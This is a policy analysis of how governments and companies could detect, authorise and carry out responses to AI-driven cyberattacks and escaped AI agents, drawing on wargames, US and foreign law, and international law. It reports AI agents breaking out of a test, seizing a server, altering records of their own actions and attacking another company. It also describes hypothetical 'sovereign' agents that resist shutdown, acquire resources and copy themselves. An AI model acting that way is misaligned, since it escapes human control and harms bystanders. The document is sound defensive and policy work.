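Some attackers benefit from a slow decision. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a game the think tank ran in July 2026, in which members of two US House committees defended American transport networks during an imagined crisis over Taiwan in summer 2027. An AI agent trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played the Chinese side. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, such as ports, railways and logistics software, and won a target by having three more tokens there than the other side.

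The Americans spread their defences widely, but the agent concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for roughly three to five days. Trains and aircraft kept running. CSIS argues that even three days could matter if troops and munitions had to pass through those ports. Leaders would also spend those days working out whether Beijing was sending a signal, preparing for war or already attacking.

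In the second move, the agent attacked the ports again, along with software and services that connect shippers, carriers and government customers. In the third, it targeted the data used to forecast demand and schedule cargo. That would make diagnosis much harder, because officials might act quickly on false information.

The game's rules set the three to five days, so the figure is not a forecast. Red Kraken also represented a system directed by a government that wanted the delay. But an escaped system that stopped the ports by accident would hold up the same ships and cause much the same confusion in Washington. In either case, port operators could reduce the damage by restoring their systems from backups or working manually, without waiting for the government to decide what Beijing intended. CSIS recommends protected backups and manual procedures.

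### Automatic responses

The FBI's notice of 5 December advises that basic containment steps, revoking credentials and isolating systems, "should be configured to execute automatically", with security staff reviewing the result afterwards. But it also tells organisations to check the addresses it lists before blocking them. Cloud companies reassign addresses, and one that an attacker used in October may belong to a harmless business by December.

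A calculation helps show which measures are suitable for automation. Suppose isolating a healthy laptop by mistake wastes 2 hours of work, while isolating one that an intruder controls saves 2,000 hours of repairs. Isolation is then worthwhile on average if the chance of an intrusion is above 0.1 percent (2 ÷ 2,002). For a hospital's whole network, a mistake might waste 4,000 hours and a correct decision might save 6,000, so the chance would have to be above 40 percent (4,000 ÷ 10,000). Hours of work are a poor measure of harm to patients, but the comparison shows why a machine might reasonably isolate a laptop on weak evidence and leave the decision about the network to a person.

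False alarms can also occur on a national scale. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reports that the FBI published its ARTEX alert during November's string of outages, although officials had not linked any of them to the tool. An automatic rule that assumed a national attack whenever several sectors failed together would probably have been triggered. But on Monday 16 November, hackers inserted malicious code into the websites of at least 178 organisations through a flaw in a service called Optimizely. An official who dismissed all of that week's problems as coincidence would have missed a real attack.

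An attacker can also trigger an automatic response deliberately. The sender of a packet writes the source address on it, and can forge that address if the attack, like Slammer, needs no reply. If a hospital automatically blocked every address that appeared to attack it, an attacker could send packets with the forged address of its blood-testing laboratory, and the hospital would cut off its own test results. An attacker who needs replies can't forge the address as easily, but can go through a relay, and the hospital would then block the relay's owner.

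The risk is much greater if the automatic system hits back. In an August 2014 interview with *WIRED*, Edward Snowden described an NSA programme called MonsterMind. He said it would watch traffic entering the United States for signs of a cyberattack and block the attack automatically, and that it could also counterattack without human involvement. He objected that attackers often route their traffic through innocent countries, so the United States might strike the wrong one. He also thought the programme would require the NSA to monitor virtually all private communications arriving from abroad. Snowden is the only source for this account. The NSA has not confirmed it, and it is not publicly known whether the agency ever built MonsterMind.

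Snowden's worry about innocent targets applies strongly to AI systems. If Hugging Face had been able to counterattack automatically in July, it might have hit the outside cloud service where OpenAI's agents had set up their relay. That would have harmed a bystander and might have destroyed the logs that later helped explain the attack.

Two states with automatic systems could also provoke each other before anybody intervened. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* notes that cyber operations between rival states have rarely led to serious escalation, partly because human operators could pause or abort them. It warns that a faster autonomous operation might spread too far, or look like an attack on nuclear command systems, before either government could explain itself. The article recommends requiring executive-level approval and a written risk assessment for high-risk offensive operations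 that use the most capable agents. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the US government promised to adopt agentic AI for both "network defense and disruption", so it may soon have to decide where to require that approval.

A sensible boundary for automated action is the edge of the defender's own network. Inside it, a machine can make minor changes that staff can undo in the morning. A person should look at the evidence before the machine acts outside it, because mistakes there affect other people, who may be unable to reverse them.

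### Permission in advance

With pre-authorisation, senior officials decide beforehand which action is permitted and under what conditions. A person still makes the final check but doesn't have to find a superior in the middle of the night. In its November alert, CISA recommends such preparation and tells organisations to rehearse their plans for attacks by AI tools.

A national agency might allow its duty officer to ask listed cloud companies to disconnect up to 50 machines for six hours if two hospitals report the same intruder within an hour. The officer would first have to check that nobody is running a test, and only the director could extend the disconnection. Requiring two reports keeps the officer from acting on a fault at one hospital. The limit on machines reduces the damage if the officer is wrong, and the six-hour expiry forces somebody to review the decision when there is more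 evidence.

Such a permission has weaknesses because officials write it for attacks they have imagined, and an attacker who learns the conditions may be able to avoid meeting them. It also doesn't help the duty officer decide on sanctions or retaliation, which should stay with political leaders. In Solar Sunrise, an officer could safely have blocked the Emirati addresses, but a standing permission to strike the suspected state would have directed American forces against Iraq.

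The conditions need a trigger, and one published scale might provide one. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, proposes a scale with a baseline and five warning levels, partly modelled on Britain's terrorism threat levels.

| Level | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No warning signs in research, testing or real use |
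| 1, low | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings of the same sign |
| 3, high | Repeated incidents with a consistent pattern, or two or more signs in one system |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Controls have failed, corrections do not work and harm is widespread |

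The scale uses seven warning signs:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal that its operators did not intend
- manipulating people
- deceiving people
- resisting shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources without permission
- competently pursuing a goal that training produced by mistake
- gradually drifting away from safe behaviour

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues want companies and governments to agree on responses before a threshold is reached. They take no position on which level applies now.

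The levels would be hard to use as triggers during an attack. The Hugging Face intrusion began in a controlled test, which suggests Level 1. But the agents also took resources without permission, altered records of their own actions and harmed another company, which sounds more like Level 4, so two duty officers could justify choosing different levels. Several of the signs would appear mainly in the developer's records, which a victim can't see. The paper also warns that at the most serious levels there may be too little time between detection and intervention to contain the system.

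The scale would be more useful for deciding how prepared to be. At Level 3, for example, an agency could put more people on the night shift and give duty officers wider permissions. To decide whether to disconnect particular machines, the agency needs signs that staff can check within minutes. The FBI's December notice lists some, including unusually fast decisions, rapid changes to requests that have just failed, and the use of newly discovered credentials. A duty officer could look for all of these in a hospital's logs without knowing whose system had left them.

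## Who may order the cut-off, at home and abroad

A duty officer's permission to have 50 machines disconnected is valid only if whoever signed it had the authority to grant it. In most countries several bodies share that authority. One can give orders to government departments but not to hospitals, another can break into servers only abroad, and nearly all their powers stop at the border. The owner of a machine can unplug it without anyone's permission, so agencies will usually start by asking the owner to do so. They need legal powers when the owner refuses, can't be found, or lives in a country whose authorities don't reply.

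### Who leads in the United States

Presidential Policy Directive 41, which Barack Obama signed in July 2016, gives federal agencies fixed roles in a "significant cyber incident". The White House (2016) defined this as an incident likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties or public health and safety. The definition covers any attacker, so officials could apply it to an AI system before they knew whose it was.

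The FBI leads *threat response*, which means investigating the attacker and disrupting the attack. CISA leads *asset response*, which means helping victims protect and repair their systems. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates intelligence, and victims run their own recovery. CISA (2025) kept these four lines of effort in its draft update of the national response plan. The FBI's and CISA's roles can conflict if a laboratory's system has escaped, because the FBI may treat the laboratory as a suspect just when CISA needs it as a partner.

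For a significant incident, the agencies form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, as they did after Russian hackers got into government networks through SolarWinds software in 2020. If its members can't settle a question, it goes to the Cyber Response Group, a committee run from the White House. Under the White House directive, that committee can send options to the deputies of the cabinet secretaries. An intruder that needs three hours to gain administrator access could finish its attack before the Cyber Response Group meets.

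CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* calls the coordination group an informal forum and finds that CISA, the national coordinator, lacks clear power to direct other agencies in a crisis. Private companies own most critical infrastructure, and they don't have to cooperate with the government unless regulation, contracts or emergency powers require it.

CISA can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies, for instance to patch a flaw or disconnect a product, but the agencies may not carry them out. Starks (2026), in *Here’s how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT*, reports that government auditors found agencies had not taken mandated steps to protect operational technology, the equipment that controls pumps, valves and other machinery.

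The 2016 arrangements appear to remain in force in December 2026. Early in the year the Trump administration planned to re-examine the directive's rules on leadership and coordination, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy*, but no replacement is public. In October the president announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms, infrastructure operators and civil society groups. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, found no sign that CISA was involved. Coordinating those dealings is also different from ordering a company to shut down a system.

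### Warrants and military orders

The FBI needs a warrant to delete software from a computer in the United States without the owner's consent. Since a rule change in December 2016, one judge can approve remote access to machines in many places if attackers have concealed where the machines are, or if the damaged machines are in at least five judicial districts. The change made it practical to clean up hundreds of Exchange servers and home routers. Judges can approve warrants by telephone, so approval can be quick. The FBI still has to explain what it will do and to which machines, and this would be harder if copies of an AI agent differed from one another.

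An American warrant gives the FBI no authority over a server in Rotterdam. Operations abroad normally fall under Title 10 of the US Code, which covers the military, or Title 50, which covers intelligence. In 2018 a classified presidential memorandum, NSPM-13, made it easier for the president to delegate approval of military cyber operations to the head of the Pentagon. The administration also planned to revise this memorandum, but again has published no result.

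In 2018 Congress also gave Cyber Command standing approval to act against an "active, systematic, and ongoing" campaign of cyberattacks by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. This is the fastest American permission for action abroad, but officials can use it only after concluding that one of those four governments is conducting the campaign, and attribution to a government is the slowest kind. They could not honestly reach that conclusion about a system that had escaped from a company or had no owner. The president could still order an operation under broader powers, but someone would first have to put the case to the White House.

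### Companies hacking for the government

On 12 August 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that allows private American companies to break into foreign criminals' systems on the government's behalf. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) puts the programme under two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security. A company proposes an operation, the directors coordinate, and one of them must approve it in writing before the company acts. The directors may not approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure people or to amount to a use of force under international law. A company that finds it has accidentally hit an American's computer must stop and report it. The government can require companies to post a bond of at least $1 million, which they forfeit if they break their contract.

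The permitted target is a "foreign group" that commits cybercrime against Americans and is neither an institutional part of a foreign government nor "wholly operated" under that government's direction. This definition covers a criminal gang abroad that runs an AI agent. It excludes a system that escaped from an American laboratory, because the laboratory isn't foreign. It is hard to call an ownerless system a group, though government lawyers might argue that the target is whoever launched it.

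Officials are to presume that a foreign group is not part of a government unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. This spares them a long investigation but makes them more likely to mistake a government group for a private one. A contractor could then set out to disrupt a gang and instead damage a foreign intelligence service. Officials made the opposite mistake in Solar Sunrise, when they suspected a state but the intruders turned out to be teenagers.

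The memorandum would allow operations against a gang that only sometimes works for an intelligence service, although CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* says it forbids operations against any state-associated group. CSIS is right that separating criminals from states can take months of intelligence work, and that the memorandum doesn't settle which legal authority the companies would act under.

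The programme had not visibly started by December. The directors had until 11 October to write its operating procedures. On 15 October, Nextgov/FCW's *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (2026) reported that the government was still recruiting people to lead the programme and that companies did not yet know how it would pay or protect them. *National cyber director defends private-sector hacking program, urges focus on security basics* (Geller, 2026) reports that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had argued that the programme would benefit all Americans. In *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, Bailey (2026) doubts that executives of the companies able to work at scale will accept such ill-defined legal and operational risks.

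Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* points out that the memorandum does not stop contractors from using AI agents to do the hacking. The article recommends that officials certify such agents beforehand and require built-in shutdown controls and tamper-proof logs. Without these safeguards, the programme could itself produce a hostile system that the government had approved.

### What companies have to report

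An agency can't use its powers against an attack it hasn't heard about. Reporting duties are patchy, and some of the most frequently cited ones are not yet in force.

| Who reports | What and how soon | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US civilian federal agencies | Cyber incidents, to CISA | In force |
| US critical infrastructure companies | Serious incidents within 72 hours, ransom payments within 24 | Rule awaiting White House approval |
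| AI developers, California | "Critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
| AI developers, New York | Safety incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| AI developers, European Union | Two days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious security breaches | Duty in force; the deadlines come from a voluntary code |
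| AI developers, US federal law | Nothing | Bill before Congress |

According to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026), the critical infrastructure rule has been at the White House since 1 October, a year after Congress's deadline for finishing it. The rule will cover victims such as power companies, but a developer would not have to report under it just because its own agent had broken into one.

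Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, asked whether state law had required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face intrusion. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, in four categories. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, so they don't apply to the intrusion. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

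OpenAI's agents may have met the first condition, though it is debatable whether breaking out of a test counts as deceiving anyone. They probably met the second, because the test was meant to elicit hacking on set tasks, not an attack on a real company. The third is the most doubtful, since the intrusion injured nobody and cost little. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the duty arguably did not apply. When it applies, a developer must report little more than the date and a short summary. In California, the report goes to the state's emergency services office, not to the FBI or CISA.

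They propose that developers report whatever would most change the government's understanding of the risk, including unexpected behaviour and security failures, before anyone is harmed. OpenAI would then probably have had to report that its agents had taken over a shared server, which it discovered before the attack on Hugging Face began. If the rule required a report only once agents had attacked an outsider, the reporting period would have started on 19 July, when OpenAI noticed the attack.

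Arnold and Llerena also suggest that incidents like this one could have fairly relaxed reporting deadlines, so that companies can concentrate on fixing the problem. That seems reasonable for understanding how the technology fails, but it works badly for attribution, because Hugging Face spent days not knowing whose agents had attacked it. Arnold and Llerena's other suggestion, a brief notice immediately and a full report later, would serve both purposes.

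The EU AI Act requires AI incident reporting, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds the scope of that duty uncertain. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, and has not said whether it told the European AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

Most federal AI measures introduced in 2026 are voluntary. The June executive order on AI and cybersecurity did not compel companies to share information about their newest models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), a law firm's note, advised companies to allow for up to 30 days of government access before a release. The White House then wrote a framework for overseeing the most powerful models and showed it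 to companies in a meeting where nobody could copy it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework had no process for publicly reporting incidents that models cause before release. The October guidance asks but does not require companies to tell the government about such incidents.

A bill that Representatives Nathaniel Moran and Ted Lieu introduced after the July intrusion would let Homeland Security order the emergency shutdown of a rogue model, according to Yes&'s *AI Broke Through Its Guardrails*. Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would make disclosure of significant incidents mandatory, according to the Center for a New American Security's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026). Voluntary sharing of cybersecurity information rests on a 2015 law, which associations of infrastructure operators asked Congress in November to renew for ten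 years, according to Geller (2026) in *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*.

### Britain, Australia, Japan and China

Britain's NCSC advises companies and has no general power to make them disconnect anything. A 1994 law lets the foreign secretary authorise GCHQ to do things abroad that would otherwise be unlawful in Britain, for up to six months at a time. In an urgent case, a senior official can sign the authorisation with the minister's express permission, but it then lasts only a few days. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, contained a power for ministers to direct regulated companies when a cyber threat endangers national security.

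Australia has the clearest last-resort powers at home. Operators of critical infrastructure must report an incident with a significant impact within 12 hours. If the incident seriously threatens the country's stability, defence or security, and no other law offers a practical response, the home affairs minister can order the operator to act. If the operator can't or won't, the minister can let the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) work on its systems directly, if the prime minister and the defence minister agree. Some data storage companies count as critical infrastructure, so ASD could in principle isolate a server running an AI system. ASD may not use these powers to retaliate against the attacker.

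Since October, Japan's police have been able to enter and disable an attacking server, including one abroad, and the prime minister can assign the Self-Defense Forces to especially serious, organised foreign attacks. The commission that supervises the collection of traffic data must approve each operation beforehand, but if there is no time, officials can report to it afterwards. If the server is abroad, they must also consult the foreign minister. Of the published systems, Japan's comes closest to what an agency would need against an autonomous attacker, because officials can act without naming a responsible state.

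China treats the problem as one of emergency management. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). The listing shows that Beijing takes the risk seriously, though not that anyone has rehearsed a response. Separate guidelines, updated that September, sort incidents at generative AI services into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automatic monitoring of model inputs and outputs. Those guidelines are advisory, but binding rules require providers that detect illegal content or misuse to stop generating it promptly and inform the authorities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). Zhang and colleagues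 consider preparation for catastrophes underdeveloped, since existing measures deal mainly with content and ordinary security.

### When the server is in another country

*Sovereignty* is a state's authority over its own territory, including the machines there, and its right to exclude that of other states. Governments disagree about whether disabling a server remotely violates it. Britain says that international law has no separate rule against such an operation, though it does prohibit coercive interference in another state's affairs. France says that any unauthorised intrusion into its systems by another state may violate French sovereignty. A government that disables a server abroad should assume that the other country will take France's view, and have a justification ready.

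The simplest justification is consent. If the country where the server is located agrees to the operation, there is no violation. Without consent, states usually discuss two other justifications, both set out in articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001.

*Countermeasures* are otherwise unlawful acts that a state takes to make another state stop violating international law or repair the damage. They must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. If a foreign intelligence service is running the attacking AI system, a victim state could disable that service's servers as a countermeasure.

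The doctrine of countermeasures works badly when no state is behind the attack. There is no state wrongdoing to respond to, and a private company's escaped experiment doesn't become a government's act merely because the company is based in that country. Countermeasures also work by putting pressure on a government, which is useless if the government doesn't control the system either. The victim state may not take countermeasures against an innocent third country that hosts a relay.

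Some lawyers would address this by holding the host country responsible for its inaction. The International Court of Justice held in 1949, in a case about mines in Albanian waters, that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. A government that had known about the server for a month and done nothing might be in breach of this duty. But governments disagree on how far the duty binds them in cyberspace, and one that learned of the server an hour ago has hardly had time to act, so it is unlikely to be in breach.

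*Necessity* excuses an otherwise unlawful act if it is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. The danger need not be anyone's fault, but a state can't plead necessity if it contributed to the danger or if the act would seriously harm an essential interest of another state. In March 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon*, registered in Liberia, ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and began leaking oil. After attempts to salvage it failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn off the oil. No country protested, and the International Law Commission later cited the case as an example of necessity.

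An ownerless AI system is more like that wreck than a hostile state, so necessity fits better. In 2024, a panel advising the Japanese government also cited necessity as a possible basis for disabling foreign servers. But the tests for necessity are strict. In 1997, the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's plea that necessity excused it from building a dam, partly because the danger was uncertain and Hungary had other ways to deal with it.

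The rule on contribution could make it harder for the countries with the leading laboratories to plead necessity. A government whose own cyber weapon had escaped could not use that plea to justify chasing it through other people's networks. If a private laboratory lost control of the system, its government would deny having contributed. The host country might answer that the government had known of such escapes since July 2026 and had left safety to voluntary guidance. No court has decided a case like this.

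### A neutral country that doesn't answer

Suppose an AI system is attacking country A's electricity network from a rented server in country N, which is otherwise uninvolved. The case and its times are invented.

| Time on Friday night | What A does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20:00 | Traces the commands to one server in N | High confidence in the machine, none about the operator |
| 20:10 | Calls the hosting company | A recording says the office opens on Monday |
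| 20:20 | Asks N's round-the-clock police contact for help | The officer needs a prosecutor, who doesn't answer |
| 21:00 | Blocks the relays inside A | The system finds new ones within minutes |
| 23:00 | Finds the system inside the controls of 90 substations | Engineers expect it to be able to cut the power by 02:00 |
| 00:30 | Warns N's embassy that it will act at 01:00 | No reply |

A country's power supply in winter is an essential interest, and a blackout expected within hours is a grave and imminent peril. It is harder to show that disabling the server is the only way to prevent the blackout. The commission's commentary rules out necessity if other lawful means exist, even if they are more expensive or less convenient. So if A can disconnect the substations from the network and run them by hand, it has to do that first. If it has crews for only 40 of them, it can plead necessity only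 to protect the other 50.

A must also know what else the server does. Taking a shop's website offline for a few hours would harm no essential interest of N, but A may not disable a server that runs N's ambulance dispatch. A must also show that disabling the server would save the substations. If the system had been running on 30 servers in nine countries, disabling one would not have saved them, and A could not have justified doing so on grounds of necessity.

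If A passes these tests, it can justify only cutting the server's network connection until N's authorities take over, leaving the disk intact and telling N exactly what it has done. Deleting the software would destroy evidence and go further than the danger requires, and disconnecting the whole data centre would almost certainly fail the tests. A valid plea doesn't settle whether A owes compensation, so A would be wise to offer to pay for the damage.

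The official who gives the order also needs authority under A's own law. In Japan, the police could act at 01:00 and report to the commission afterwards. In the United States, the decision would probably go to the president or the head of the Pentagon, because Congress's standing approval covers only the four named states. In either case, officials have to assemble the evidence for every test before the deadline, which is a good reason to write down the questions beforehand.

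Necessity is also easy to abuse, since the state that invokes it is the first to judge whether its conditions are met. A government that wanted to get into a rival's server could claim that a dangerous AI was running there. Publishing the technical evidence afterwards would help others tell an emergency from a pretext, though an agency may be reluctant to reveal how it found the machine.

### Whom to call

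In that example, everything would have been easier if one person in N had answered the telephone. The Budapest Convention's contact points exist for such calls, but their main job is to preserve and pass on evidence, so the officer who answers may have no power to disconnect a server. Agreements between police forces would be more useful here if they named somebody on duty who could both preserve logs and disconnect servers.

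The Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) are better connected because their signals agencies have shared intelligence since the 1940s. If the attacking server were in Manchester, the NSA could pass what it knew to GCHQ without first deciding whether to trust the British agency. A British authority or the hosting company would still have to disconnect the server, acting under British law. The alliance therefore saves time in sharing evidence and persuading partners to act, but only when the server is in one of the five countries.

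The United States and China need a channel for AI incidents more than allied governments do, but they have less existing cooperation to build on. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. When the two presidents met again in November, Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Public accounts do not specify who would answer a call, how quickly, or what counts as an incident.

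Past experience suggests that hotlines work reliably only when both sides want to talk. In October 2016 the Obama administration used a link set up for cyber incidents to warn Moscow about interference in the American election, and Moscow received the message. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary.

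An AI incident may give both governments a stronger reason to answer each other's calls. Suppose a Chinese company's agents escape and attack an American port. Beijing could say within an hour that the attack was unintended, and prove it by naming the servers and shutting them down. Without the call, Washington might spend that hour looking for signs of an invasion of Taiwan. But Beijing would have to admit that a Chinese system was doing the damage, and a government may hesitate to admit that to a rival. The European code addresses the same reluctance among companies by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The two governments could agree on a similar rule, and on a short list of facts to share in the first call, such as addresses, the type of model and whether anyone still controls it.

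### Whether to create a dedicated unit

The argument for a new body starts with the government's dispute with Anthropic in June 2026, which took two advanced models offline for over two weeks. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) describes the dispute as a "pickup game" in which both sides made up the rules as they went. Hersman wants an AI threat fusion centre, where government and company staff would combine what they know. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy has proposed a "federal fusion point for AI risk information", and CNAS has called for more information-sharing with the industry. CSIS wants a physical operations centre for the Unified Coordination Group, partly because a large attack might disrupt the networks officials would use to talk to each other.

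These are mostly proposals to share information. Hersman is mainly concerned with people misusing powerful models, for example to make biological weapons. CNAS responded to the July intrusion by asking for mandatory reporting and a bigger budget for CAISI, not for a team to stop attacks. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) comes closer to a response unit, since under its regime the government would act on reported incidents to neutralise the threat. After the summer's incidents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI also called for "well-defined government response capabilities".

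In July, if OpenAI had reported the server its agents took over, a fusion centre holding that report and Hugging Face's report to law enforcement could have suggested a connection up to four days before the companies made it themselves. But no law clearly required OpenAI to report it, and the company thought it had dealt with the problem, so a centre would have received only Hugging Face's report.

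The best argument against a new unit is that it would take staff from bodies that are already short of them. CAISI has about $10 million a year, according to CNAS, compared with roughly $88 million for Britain's AI Security Institute. Staffing one desk around the clock takes about five people, since a week has 168 hours and each person can cover perhaps 33 after leave and training. Six desks, one each for the FBI, CISA, the NSA, CAISI, the State Department and liaison with companies, would need about 30 people. At an assumed $250,000 each, they would cost $7.5 million a year, three-quarters of CAISI's budget.

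A separate unit might also be out of practice when it was needed. Incident responders do most of the work involved in stopping an AI agent, such as reading logs, cancelling credentials and calling cloud companies, every week against human hackers. The American experience with fusion centres is also discouraging. After the attacks of September 2001, the federal government helped to set up dozens of these centres to share intelligence on terrorism, but a Senate investigation found in 2012 that much of what they produced was late, poor or useless. Companies may also share little with a centre if they expect regulators and prosecutors to read what they send.

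These objections apply less to a small desk inside an existing agency. CISA already works with the victims, and the FBI can go to a judge, but neither has someone on duty at all hours who knows how AI agents behave and can reach the developers and cloud companies directly. The desk would need no new powers over companies, but it would need the right to wake the officials who already have them. The government could test the desk cheaply by having its staff call every number on their list, unannounced, at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and count how many people answer.

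## Last-resort measures against a system that has spread

An attack could continue even if every official on the list responds immediately and cloud companies are stopping servers in a dozen countries, if the system starts new copies faster than the companies can find the old ones. The remaining measures would hurt everybody who uses the same networks. No published account describes a government using one against an AI system, so this section relies mostly on analysts' inference, checked where possible against past events.

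### How an attack could get that far

Targeted cut-offs fail only if the system meets four conditions at once. It must have its own copy of a capable model, because otherwise a provider can cut it off. It must gain suitable servers, stolen or rented, faster than defenders remove them. Some of those servers must be in countries whose authorities can't or won't help. Each copy must also be able to keep operating if it loses contact with the others.

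The cost of servers is a serious obstacle for a system that has spread. If a server that can run a large model rents for $30 an hour, a thousand of them cost about $263 million a year. The company Chainalysis estimates that all the world's ransomware gangs together collected roughly $800 million in 2024. One server can run many agents at once, and the system could steal server time instead of renting it. But whoever pays for a stolen server will eventually investigate the heavy use.

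In November 2026, CNAS published *Sovereign Agents: The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control*, by Ben Hayum and two colleagues. According to *Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026), a summary that an AI agent wrote for a personal blog, the paper's main distinction is between "persistent" agents, which are outside human control but still pursue a fixed goal, and "sovereign" agents, which pursue their own survival indefinitely. An agent is minimally sovereign if it can keep its own model and hardware running and change its own goals. "Expanded" sovereignty adds five abilities: acquiring resources, multiplying, coordinating with other agents, resisting shutdown and improving itself. According to Hermes, CNAS expects sovereign agents to be possible soon, if they are not already.

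An agent that keeps one rented server running and rewrites its own goals would have minimal sovereignty. That alone would not make the loss of control irreversible, because a single cloud company could still shut the agent down. The danger comes mostly from an agent copying itself and acquiring resources.

Hyperdimensional's *on the loose*, an essay on AI policy, goes further than CNAS and calls such agents inevitable. Its author has met people, some of them wealthy, who say they intend to release swarms of these agents. The essay says the only built-in limit on their numbers is the cost of computing. It considers human extinction unlikely, and would let law-abiding agents trade openly under a permanent identifier to give them less reason to turn to crime.

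Other specialists, such as Matt Tait and Ciaran Martin, are much more doubtful. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) observe in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that many catastrophe scenarios depend on capabilities nobody has yet demonstrated.

The incidents of summer 2026 don't settle whether AI agents could pay for servers, multiply and survive a search. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) records that no agents left OpenAI's network. They sent commands to outside machines, but the models kept running on OpenAI's hardware. Hyperdimensional points out that they neither copied their weights nor tried to obtain replacement computing power, so somebody could have shut them down.

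### A nuclear burst in space

The fullest public study of last-resort measures is *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), by a physical scientist at RAND. Vermeer assumes that a system outside human control has spread around the world or soon will, and that officials have already judged it an imminent and catastrophic threat to human well-being and to the survival of the US government. He examines three measures that the United States might conceivably carry out quickly and alone. He told Vox, in *How to kill a rogue AI*, that people bring up such "wild options" as if they were viable.

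The most destructive measure is to explode nuclear warheads high above the earth. Each explosion sends out an electromagnetic pulse that induces sudden high voltages in wires and circuits. In July 1962, an American high-altitude nuclear test called Starfish Prime put out streetlights in Honolulu, about 1,400 kilometres away, and damaged several satellites.

An electromagnetic pulse would be meant to destroy the electronics that the AI system runs on, but nobody can predict how many machines would fail. At full strength the pulse would induce about 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, enough to ruin many small components. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field to about a tenth, and large data centres may well have similar shielding. Vermeer thinks the uncertainty can't be resolved without setting off a real pulse.

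It would also take many warheads. One burst produces a field above three-quarters of full strength over perhaps 100,000 square kilometres, about the area of South Korea. Covering the mainland United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 bursts, and a tenth of the world's land would take about 150.

The electromagnetic pulse would severely damage the power grids and telephone networks that people would need to fight whatever was left of the system. If some copies survived on shielded machines or in backups, the attack could leave humanity worse off than the system. Other nuclear powers would see what looked exactly like the start of a nuclear war and might retaliate with nuclear weapons.

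Vermeer concludes that using electromagnetic pulses to disable the machines running the system may not be viable. Officials who know where the machines are could cut the power to a data centre or a region instead, and without that knowledge they would have to pulse whole continents.

### Shutting down the internet

Shutting down the internet would be meant to stop the system from copying itself and its copies from working together. The internet has no single off switch, so Vermeer considers three ways to approximate one.

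| What stops working | Who would have to act | What might still work |
|---|---|---|
| Routes: networks withdraw their announcements of which addresses they can reach | Nearly all the big backbone companies, most of them probably outside the US | Links through smaller networks and private lines |
| Names: the root servers at the top of the internet's directory stop answering | 12 operators, nine of them based in the US | Stored answers for about a day, and direct connections by address |
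| Physical links: crews disconnect exchange points and undersea cables | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites | Private links, satellites and lines within countries |

Vermeer regards the directory as the easiest of these targets, because the three foreign operators are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly to the United States. Losing the directory would also hinder an AI system less than losing any of the other targets, because software can store a list of addresses and doesn't need the names that people rely on.

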